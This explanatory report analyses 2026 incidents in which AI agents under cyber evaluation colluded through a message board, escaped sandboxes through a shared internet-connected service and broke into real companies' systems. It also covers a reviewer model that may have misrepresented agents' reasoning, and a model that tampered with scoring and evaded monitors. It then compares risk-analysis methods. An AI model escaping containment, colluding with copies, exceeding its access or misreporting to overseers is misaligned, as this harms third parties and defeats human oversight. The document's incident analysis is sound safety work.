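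In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into flawed software and retrieve a hidden string of text. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters, instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain them in its products. Most of the later trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents (copies of a model working on their own with software tools) later discussed with one another.

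With the filters off, OpenAI relied on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in this service and used it to exchange messages and escape the sandboxes. The barrier around the agents and the barriers between them both depended on this service, although a risk register might list them as two safeguards.

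OpenAI had several chances to notice. According to its technical report, agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw both this and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The next day, the response team found that an intruder had administrator-level control. The team rebuilt the service and closed the flaws it knew about, but its leaders didn't know about the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

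By 8 July agents were back on the internet. They reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and continued until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board that week and about 700 that joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems.

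Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives a longer window, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. METR also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, so no outsider has published a check of the missed warnings. OpenAI had little reason to invent them, though, because they led to bad press such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

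Perrow's idea of complexity fits the incident well, because few people would have connected a service for installing software with a break-in at another company. His idea of tight coupling fits only the end of the incident. Agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's production systems, but 46 days had passed since they first reached the internet in May, and 14 since the on-call staff decided not to stop the run. One person with the authority to halt the tests and knowledge of both the May and June warnings could have prevented the attack, so the incident doesn't show that such accidents are inevitable. It suggests that several teams each knew part of what was happening and that nobody was responsible for combining what they knew.

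OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of both security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). An assessor who looked at only one of these beforehand would probably have caught some of the conditions that led to it and missed others.

| Condition | Would a cyber-only assessment catch it? | Would a misalignment-only assessment catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model skilled at breaking into systems | Yes, since the test existed to measure this | No |
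| A tendency to cheat on hard or impossible tasks | Only as a reason to distrust the scores | Yes, if it covered unreleased research models |
| A shared service connected to the internet | Yes, if it treated the model as the attacker | Probably not |
| No monitoring of the model's reasoning during tests | Probably not | Yes, if it covered tests as well as products |
| Warnings that stayed with separate teams | No | No |
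| Passwords that outsiders had left exposed online | No | No |

The serious danger came from a model that was both inclined to look up the answers and able to break into the place where it expected to find them. Each trait looks manageable alone. OpenAI says that most cheating by its models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, which an assessor of misalignment could reasonably have rated a nuisance. An assessor of cyber risk would mainly have asked whether the model could help a criminal. OpenAI makes a similar point about attackers in general, who can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

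OpenAI also says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, already covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. The claim may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run, which the on-call staff had declined to do in June.

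OpenAI could have taken an easier precaution by keeping the instructions and software setup from its products. In early experiments after the incident, its models attacked outside systems less than one-hundredth as often with these in place. OpenAI probably needed to switch off the filters that block hacking in order to measure hacking ability. It had less need to remove the instructions telling the models to stay within bounds, but it had switched off several safeguards together.

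### One contractor for several competitors

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, from three separate incidents, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incident was in April. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. The machines were supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet, and neither company noticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

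Anthropic then searched much more widely, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By then the company had found a fourth incident, and it says the same partner had built all four evaluations.

Two of Anthropic's competitors, Meta and OpenAI, had incidents involving the same contractor, Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular operated the environment in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems, and that an Irregular spokesperson traced this to the issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular also ran the tests behind a separate incident that OpenAI reported on 4 August. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, began in OpenAI's own test environment. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches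 Shared the Same Testing Vendor* obscures this difference by listing the break-in among three incidents with "one supply chain problem".

Irregular has acknowledged that it "unintentionally" gave models internet access, according to CyberScoop. It has not said how often. The Record notes that the company's review used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead of giving a total.

A contractor can be a common cause of failure at several developers even when each has estimated its own risk correctly. Suppose three developers each face a 5% yearly chance that their outside tester leaves a dangerous connection open. If they use separate testers whose mistakes are independent, all three would be affected in the same year about once in 8,000 years. If they share a tester whose mistakes reach every customer, that would happen about once in 20 years. Each developer's own risk is 5% either way,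 so none has a reason of its own to avoid the popular contractor. The extra risk falls on everyone else, who may have to deal with several incidents at once and would lose several companies' safety tests if the contractor had to stop work.

Competitors also have difficulty discovering the link, because each knows only its own contract and test results and has commercial reasons to keep both private. Only the contractor can see every company's contract and results. Anthropic found the open connection because it checked after an unrelated accident at a rival.

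The misunderstanding also weakened another safeguard, Claude's own judgement. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude at first treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise. The three models involved then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and persuaded itself that it was not. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in. Three incidents with no controlled comparison can't show that newer models are safer, as Anthropic warns. They do show that a model's good behaviour is a poor backup for a sandbox if the same mistake opens the sandbox and leaves the model misinformed.

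Sharing a contractor also has advantages. A specialist can learn from one customer's problem and fix it for the others. Bringing all the tests in-house wouldn't necessarily be safer, since OpenAI's own environment failed too.

ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the summer's incidents as one failure repeated, because the remedies differ. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, while Claude used a connection that somebody had left open. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately connected its test to the internet, and it reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But in all these cases the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what a model could do. A shared practice can cause failures at companies that have no supplier in common, just as a faulty maintenance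 procedure can cause failures under every crew that follows it at a power plant.

### Models that check other models

Developers increasingly use their models to write software, run tests and watch other models, and often they have little choice. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

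METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR worries that Sol's summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. METR noticed no specific lie, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

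Anthropic relied on its own model in much the same way. Its search for further incidents used a simple scan followed by Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts of Claude. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This result would be expected if no others existed, but also if Claude tends to miss the same things when reviewing as when working.

Two papers from 2025 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public collections of test results and on a task in which models screened job applicants. In one collection, which used multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers.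 Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% figure applies only after both models have gone wrong, so a developer would also need to know how often that happens. Suppose it runs two models on each problem and looks more closely whenever they disagree, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers random, they will give the same wrong answer in 0.33% of cases, and the developer will miss those. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it will miss 0.6%. If they also tend to fail on the same problems, so that the second is wrong half the time when the first is, it will miss 3%. (The 10% and the half are invented.)

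Shashwat Goel and colleagues dealt with a related difficulty in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so plain agreement exaggerates how alike they are. Their measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

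Two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options have an expected agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found, across more than a hundred models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

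A similar problem had already appeared in software written by people. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, several versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone. A developer that uses a rival's model as a second reviewer should therefore expect some benefit, but much less than an independent check would give.

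It is unclear how well these results apply to safety work. Exam questions differ from transcripts of a break-in, and the models in both 2025 papers are now old. Reviewing can also be easier than behaving well. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on a sample of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, although it is also an OpenAI model. A copy of a model with different instructions and no task of its own to finish may be a decent check on it.

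A single flaw in training can also cause several kinds of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring, get around the monitoring meant to catch it and, to satisfy an automatic grader, give advice on making biological weapons. A developer that assessed biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks separately would find a problem in each, but might not realise that they had the same cause. However, Anthropic had picked the tasks because they were flawed, and when it ran the cybersecurity simulations on several of its released models, none behaved as badly.

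Anthropic had found a similar link by accident in the spring. It was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and discovered that some training runs had rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its thinking. Such a fault could make a model worse and also make the change harder for monitors to detect.

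### Pauses, lost time and pressure to catch up

After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the research model. It paused one stage of training for the models it was preparing to release, held back its largest planned training run, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It said these steps came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also shelved a planned release that autumn. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and stopped its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

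Those incidents led to more safety work. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in all tests and training runs where they use tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to check that each task has a solution.

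Disclosure helped too. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar problems, and Anthropic's findings drew attention to Irregular. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. If disclosing problems harms a company too much, its rivals may lose their best source of warnings.

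Companies can also move staff to safety work before an incident forces them to. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left training work for safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, but Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially external ones. Irregular's connection stayed open throughout. Even a large, well-funded effort can leave a gap if its leaders focus on particular dangers, in this case mainly attacks on Anthropic's own systems.

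An incident could also make the next one more likely. A company that pauses training falls behind schedule while still paying for computing, and its managers may try to recover the time by shortening tests. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this in 2026. If it happens, it may first show up in how staff treat alerts. OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June that they didn't need to stop a test. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use longer. Both companies' new procedures still need someone to decide whether an alert is real, and that person will find it harder to stop a training run that is already two months late.

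Competition adds to the pressure, and Anthropic wants the industry to agree on a way to slow down together. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business supported such a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". Most of the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown are Nvidia's, but Huang's point about the law has some merit. If developers were liable for the damage their agents do, each would have a reason to slow down without waiting for the others.

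David Robinson led OpenAI's work on safety transparency and left after more than three years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they appear, and that this makes failures certain. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who design systems so that no single fault or human error leads to disaster.

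Tom's Hardware includes no reply from OpenAI, but the company conceded part of the criticism in its own account from August. It said that the incident should never have happened and that, with hindsight, some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It also promised preventive measures, such as continuous simulated attacks on its own sandboxes and slowing the development of new capabilities when its safeguards fall behind. It made those promises after an incident, as Robinson would have predicted. OpenAI's dispute with the *Financial Times* over whether it had disbanded its preparedness team concerned changes made in the same few weeks.

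Robinson knew the company from the inside, but his is one person's view, and he compares it with industries that built their redundancy largely in response to crashes and meltdowns. Aviation could learn that way because each accident was limited to one or two aircraft. His argument is strongest for an irreversible failure, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI system, because developers would have no later model to apply the lesson to.

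## Methods that map how risks interact

A developer can use four techniques from older industries to find shared weaknesses before an accident. Causal mapping and cross-impact analysis trace how events affect one another. Bow tie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focus on safeguards and how they might fail. Koessler and Schuett review all four for AI companies, and none requires the long accident record that AI developers lack. The fictional developer is a convenient test case because its weakness is already known. Financial strain makes testing, monitoring and incident response all more likely to fail.

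### Causal mapping

A group draws a causal map using only what its members know, so it matters who attends. For the fictional developer, the group should include someone from finance as well as the heads of testing, monitoring and incident response.

They begin by listing events, worded so that everyone can tell which direction is bad ("slower incident response", say, instead of "incident response"). Then they sort the events into clusters. This developer might have a cluster about money (lost customers, lower revenue, financial strain), one about decisions (a hiring freeze, an earlier release date), one about safeguards (weaker testing, weaker monitoring, slower incident response) and one about harm (a serious incident). Next they draw an arrow wherever they think one event leads to another:

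- Lower revenue leads to financial strain.
- Financial strain leads to a hiring freeze and an earlier release date.
- The hiring freeze leads to weaker testing, weaker monitoring and slower incident response.
- The earlier release date also leads to weaker testing.
- Weaker testing, weaker monitoring and slower incident response each make a serious incident more likely.
- A serious incident leads to lost customers, and lost customers lead to lower revenue.

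Finally, the group looks for hubs and loops. The hiring freeze is a hub because it has three outgoing arrows, more than any other event. There are also four loops. One runs from a serious incident to lost customers, lower revenue, financial strain, the hiring freeze, weaker testing and back to a serious incident. Two others go through monitoring or incident response instead of testing, and the fourth goes through the earlier release date.

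Tracing the loops helps the company choose a remedy. Better testing weakens only two of the four. Protecting the safety teams' hiring from cuts breaks three, but the company could still move the release up and give even a fully staffed testing team too little time. A cash reserve weakens all four, because every loop passes through financial strain.

These loops all make things worse, and a map with only such loops would make a downward spiral look inevitable. But a serious incident can also lead a company to put more people on safety work, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. To tell the two kinds of loop apart, participants mark an arrow with a plus if more of one thing brings more of the other, and with a minus if it brings less. A loop amplifies a change if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and dampens it if the number is odd. The path from serious incidents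 to safety staff (plus), from safety staff to weak testing (minus) and from weak testing back to serious incidents (plus) has one minus sign, so the loop dampens change.

According to Koessler and Schuett, researchers have used causal maps to look for warning signs of transformative AI and to find feedback loops in AI regulation. In one loop, ineffective rules reduce support for new ones. Causal mapping is fairly simple and quick, although a group can be hard to steer. Software for it often costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and lets people contribute anonymously, which may help someone who wants to name the finance chief's decision as a cause.

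The main weakness is that the arrows don't show how strong each effect is. The arrow from the hiring freeze to weaker testing looks the same whether a freeze makes failures 12% more likely or ten times more likely. For the fictional developer, the joint risk would be negligible in the first case and serious in the second. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real decisions about trade-offs. Participants can add weights to the arrows, but the weights are usually opinions too. Participants can also easily draw too many arrows. Nine events allow 72 arrows, and a group that draws most of them has learned very little.

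### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, quantifies how events affect each other's likelihood. Experts estimate how likely each event is within some period, and then how likely it would be if each of the other events happened on its own. They can answer with probabilities or on a scale, such as −3 to 3. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies try probabilities.

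Suppose the fictional developer's staff give these answers for the coming year. Each row covers one event, and incident response is left out to keep the table small.

| Event | Probability overall | If there is strain | If testing fails | If monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial strain | 0.20 | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Testing fails | 0.056 | 0.40 | – | 0.15 |
| Monitoring fails | 0.056 | 0.20 | 0.15 | – |

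The analyst then checks whether the answers can all be true. For any two events A and B,

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The two failures pass this check, since 0.056 × 0.15 is the same in either direction. Strain and monitoring come close enough, at 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040 and 0.056 × 0.70 = 0.039.

The answers about strain and testing are inconsistent. They imply that strain and a testing failure occur together with probability 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, but the overall probability of a testing failure is only 0.056. The overall probability includes failures in strained years, so it must be at least 0.08.

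The arithmetic shows that an answer is wrong, but not which one. If the head of testing took the 0.056 from good records and the 0.40 from memories of one terrible year, the 0.40 is probably too high, and 0.20 would fit the other answers. But the 0.056 could be wrong instead. If testing fails 2% of the time in normal years and 40% of the time in strained ones, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.096. The probability that all three safeguards fail together would then be 0.0032 instead of 0.0016. The experts have to discuss which answer to change, and that discussion may be the method's most useful result.

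Once the answers are consistent, a computer simulates the year many times. In a common version, it picks an event at random, determines by chance whether the event happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, and repeats this until it has covered them all. Analysts count how often each combination of events occurs. They can also change one estimate and rerun the simulation to see which events most influence the rest.

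Koessler and Schuett warn that such simulations focus on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. For the fictional developer, strain and the three safeguards can combine in 16 ways. In 10,000 simulated years, about 7,530 would have no strain and no failures, about 1,020 would have strain but no failures, and only about 16 would have strain and a failure of all three safeguards. That last combination is the twelfth most likely, so a report on the ten most likely scenarios would omit it. If the analyst simulated only 1,000 years, it would have a one-in-five chance of never occurring. Running more simulations and ranking the results by harm as well as frequency would solve this problem, but it wouldn't correct a bad guess about how often the extreme event happens.

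Another limitation is that the experts answer questions only about pairs. Even if every answer were accurate, and incident response had the same figures as the other two safeguards, the probability of all three failing together could be anything from zero to 0.8% a year. The figure of 16 in 10,000 also depends on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently within each type of year. Such assumptions are explicit in probability models such as Bayesian networks.

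The number of questions also grows quickly, since ten events require 100 estimates from each expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 types of risk would be over five years. A cross-impact study of the same list would need 576 probabilities. Finding people to answer would be harder too. Participants rated only the domains they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 respondents. Even fewer people would know enough about both cyberattacks and biology to estimate how an incident in one changes the risk in the other.

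Koessler and Schuett found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate, but no empirical studies of its accuracy. Making the answers consistent removes some errors, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The analysis can take several months.

The example they give from AI concerns the world as a whole. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in government and industry about the likelihood and impact of different AI developments. Kilian and his co-authors call their approach a "hierarchical complex systems framework", and Koessler and Schuett count it as cross-impact analysis. It produced four groups of possible futures:

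- slow progress in a world of protectionist, isolated countries;
- moderate progress that moves power from governments to the leading AI companies;
- moderate progress in which many weaker systems spread through the economy;
- fast progress under central control in a non-Western country.

Each group has its own risks. The survey also found rising concern about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence. It shows that the approach can organise a large and uncertain subject, but it doesn't show whether the resulting scenarios are accurate. It wasn't designed to examine how safeguards fail together inside one company.

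### Bow tie analysis

In a bow tie analysis, an analyst writes an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left, and its consequences on the right. Lines connect the causes and consequences to the event, so the drawing looks like a bow tie. The analyst then places each safeguard on the line it is meant to interrupt. Safeguards on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right limit the damage.

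For the fictional developer, the event in the middle could be a customer getting the model to attack a computer network. One cause is that training made the model better at hacking than anyone at the company realised, and another is that the customer found a way around its filters. Testing before release belongs on both of those lines. On the right, the attack might spread to other networks, or other customers might copy the method. Monitoring and incident response belong on those lines. A manager can quickly see which lines have no safeguard.

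Nothing in the drawing connects the three safeguards. A manager who reads it will probably assume they fail independently, which makes a triple failure at this developer look about nine times less likely than it is. Koessler and Schuett say the basic technique assumes a linear chain of events and leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and safeguards.

Fuller versions partly fix this by adding escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a safeguard or make it fail. The analyst can attach "hiring freeze" to testing as an escalation factor and add an exemption for testers as a safeguard against it. But the freeze also affects monitoring and incident response. If the testers write "staff leaving", the monitoring team writes "backlog of alerts" and the incident team writes "gaps in the on-call rota", nobody may notice that all three have the same cause.

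A company could find escalation factors shared between its bow ties with little effort by agreeing on a list of names for them and searching all the diagrams for repeats. If "hiring freeze" appears on three safeguards in the cyber diagram and three more in the biology diagram, it is a common cause. A bow tie still doesn't show the loop that was easy to see in the causal map, because it runs only from left to right and has no arrow from lost revenue on the right back to the hiring freeze on the left.

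Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests using traditional techniques for linear paths from hazard to harm, and STPA for paths with feedback loops or cascades. Chin classes the misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as linear. This is a fair description of the attacker's actions, but it is less accurate for the developer, where the safeguards against that attacker may all depend on one budget. A bow tie that describes the attack well can therefore still overstate the strength of the defences.

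A good bow-tie diagram would also be useful to an attacker, since it shows where the defences are weak. Companies therefore have to restrict who sees it, so it is harder for one team to spot a problem in another team's diagram.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems, particularly those that contain software. She argued that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because someone acts on a mistaken idea of what the rest of the system is doing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of methods for general-purpose AI, distinguishes STPA from bow tie analysis on the grounds that STPA covers interactions between components as possible causes of harm.

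The analyst starts with the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the fictional developer, a loss might be serious harm to people outside the company, and the hazard might be selling a model whose dangers nobody has properly reviewed.

The next stage is to diagram who controls what. The chief executive sets the release date, the finance chief pays for the safety review, and the safety lead runs the review and reports the results. In STPA, each of these people is a controller, their decisions and instructions are control actions, and the information they get back is feedback. A controller can also be software, such as a program that blocks suspicious requests.

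The analyst then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. For the finance chief's decision to pay for the safety review, the results might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Example at the fictional developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The finance chief refuses the money, and the company releases the model without a review |
| The action itself creates the hazard | The money covers only the tests designed for the previous, weaker model |
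| The timing or order is wrong | The finance chief holds the money back until the next quarter, and the review starts after the release |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The money runs out two weeks into a six-week review |

The last stage is to work out why a sensible person would do any of these things. In the case of the delay until the next quarter, the finance chief is trying to make the cash last and gets monthly figures on spending, but no report of which releases are waiting for a review. The previous review finished early, so a short delay looks harmless. The chief executive assumes the safety team will finish on time, as it always has. The safety lead knows it won't, but can't move the release date.

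Nobody in this story broke a rule or did a job badly, and an analyst looking for a faulty component wouldn't find one. But the explanation suggests that the company could forbid releases before the review ends, give the safety lead the power to enforce that, and require anyone proposing a cut to name the releases it would affect.

To find the common cause as well, the analyst has to draw testing, monitoring and incident response in the same diagram. The diagram will then show that the finance chief's decision to hold back spending is unsafe for all three safeguards. STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so it can't show how much this matters.

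In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, and the agent might send secret code to outsiders. Mylius worked from another group's published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He concentrated on one of 18 hazards and explored four unsafe control actions in detail. The causes he found included software faults, people whom the agent could influence, and conflicts between teams.

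In one of his scenarios, staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay shutting the system down because of commercial pressure. The company wants to finish urgent research, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. OpenAI's on-call staff made a somewhat similar decision in June 2026, when they let a test continue after an alert, though nobody has shown that commercial pressure was the reason.

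The trial shows that an analyst can use STPA to connect a business motive with a failed safeguard, but it isn't strong evidence that STPA works better than the alternatives. The safety case was a sketch that wasn't meant to be complete, so it was bound to have gaps. Nobody applied another method to the same scenario, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also left out pre-deployment testing. He recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developer.

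STPA has a reputation for being slow, which Mylius disputes with an example from Google. Two engineers there spent five months part-time using it to study a service's reliability. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a large benefit for the effort, although people who know how an incident happened may overestimate how likely they were to foresee it.

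Mylius expects someone who already works in system safety to learn STPA in a few weeks. He also suggests that language models could do some of the work, since the method divides it into small, well-defined steps. A developer that used models this way would face the same problem METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model would be looking for weaknesses in the safeguards that restrain models like it.

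STPA's inventors say it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, while some other risk researchers think it may just find different ones. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to start with bow tie analysis and save STPA for complicated problems.

### How the four methods compare

| Method | Effort | What it reveals about the fictional developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
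| Causal mapping | Low | The loops from an incident to lost revenue to more strain, and the hiring freeze as a hub | The strength of each link |
| Cross-impact analysis | High: up to several months | Estimates that contradict one another, and how much likelier each failure is under strain | Joint failures of three or more safeguards, unless the analyst adds assumptions; often the rare extremes |
| Bow tie analysis | Low | Causes and consequences with no safeguard, and conditions that weaken a safeguard if the analyst adds escalation factors | Loops, and shared causes that teams describe in different words |
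| STPA | High, though Google's pilot needed only two part-time engineers | How a reasonable budget decision can delay a safety review, and who lacks the power to stop it | Probabilities, and anything outside the system that the analyst has drawn |

For a developer worried about financial strain, causal mapping is probably the best place to start, because it takes little effort and is the only one of the four methods that shows feedback loops at a glance. The company can then use STPA on the one or two decisions that turn out to be hubs, such as the hiring freeze. Cross-impact analysis is harder to justify because it takes months and nobody has tested its accuracy, but its consistency check is useful on its own and takes only a few minutes with a calculator and three or four estimates.

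### The objection that maps only record beliefs

All four methods found the fictional developer's weakness because the story already included it. A critic could fairly say that something similar happens at real companies, where people draw the connections they already believe in and the finished diagram then looks like evidence for them. Koessler and Schuett partly concede this for bow ties, which they say may often make existing knowledge explicit without generating new knowledge. The problem is greater for catastrophic AI risks, where experts often dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

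Recording beliefs can still be useful when different people know different parts of the problem. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different OpenAI teams had each seen part of the trouble. If they had drawn one map together, they could have seen, without any new facts, that the problem was bigger than a crashed service. But someone would first have had to realise that those teams should be brought together.

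The objection is stronger when everybody makes the same mistake. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular realised that their test machines were connected to the internet, so a causal map by the two companies would have shown the machines as offline. STPA gives an analyst a better chance of finding such a mistake, because the analyst asks what feedback a controller gets that a safeguard is working. Somebody at Anthropic could have answered "none" without suspecting that anything was wrong. The confirmation Anthropic now requests from outside testers before each evaluation provides that feedback.

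Participants can reduce the problem by drawing their own maps before they meet. A group that draws a map together may follow its most senior member and miss disagreements that separate maps would show.

A company can also treat the arrows as predictions and check them. If an arrow runs from hiring freezes to slower incident response, response times should have got longer after the last freeze. If they didn't, the company should remove the arrow or explain why the next freeze would be different. This check works for common events like slow responses and missed alerts, but much less well for arrows that end in a catastrophe, because a company can compare those only with near misses and disasters elsewhere.

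## Methods that put numbers on dependent risks

A causal map can show that a hiring freeze weakens three safeguards at once, but a board choosing between a larger cash reserve and more testers needs to know roughly how much that matters. Engineers, statisticians, insurers and bank supervisors have developed ways to estimate the combined harm from several risks. Most of these methods are decades old, though Ziosi and colleagues find that people have made fairly little use of established risk analysis for frontier AI. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but it is hard to find a believable number for how strongly the risks depend on each other.

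### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with a harmful event and works backwards through its causes, joining them with gates. An AND gate requires all the causes below it to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. For the fictional developer, the event at the top is a serious problem that gets past every safeguard, and an AND gate joins the failures of testing, monitoring and incident response. The usual calculation multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate, so three failures at 0.056 each give 0.000176. This repeats the error of treating the failures as independent.

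If one cause disables several safeguards outright, the analyst can account for it by entering it under each safeguard as the same event. Suppose a budget cut with a probability of 0.01 stops both testing and monitoring, and each also fails independently with probability 0.05. Each safeguard then fails with probability 0.0595, and multiplying the two as if they were independent gives 0.0035. But the cut alone stops both, so the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² = 0.0125. As with bow ties, this method works only if every team uses the same name for the cut.

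Strain at the fictional developer makes failures more likely but not certain, so the analyst has to calculate the tree separately for strained and normal years. The weighted average of the two results is 0.0016, which is the correct answer.

An event tree runs forwards. It starts with the serious problem and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying along the worst path gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the path:

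0.056 × 0.149 × 0.193 = 0.0016

The result depends on how the analyst asks for the numbers. If asked how often the team fails, the head of incident response would correctly answer 5.6%. But for the tree, the analyst needs to know how often the team fails when testing and monitoring have both already failed.

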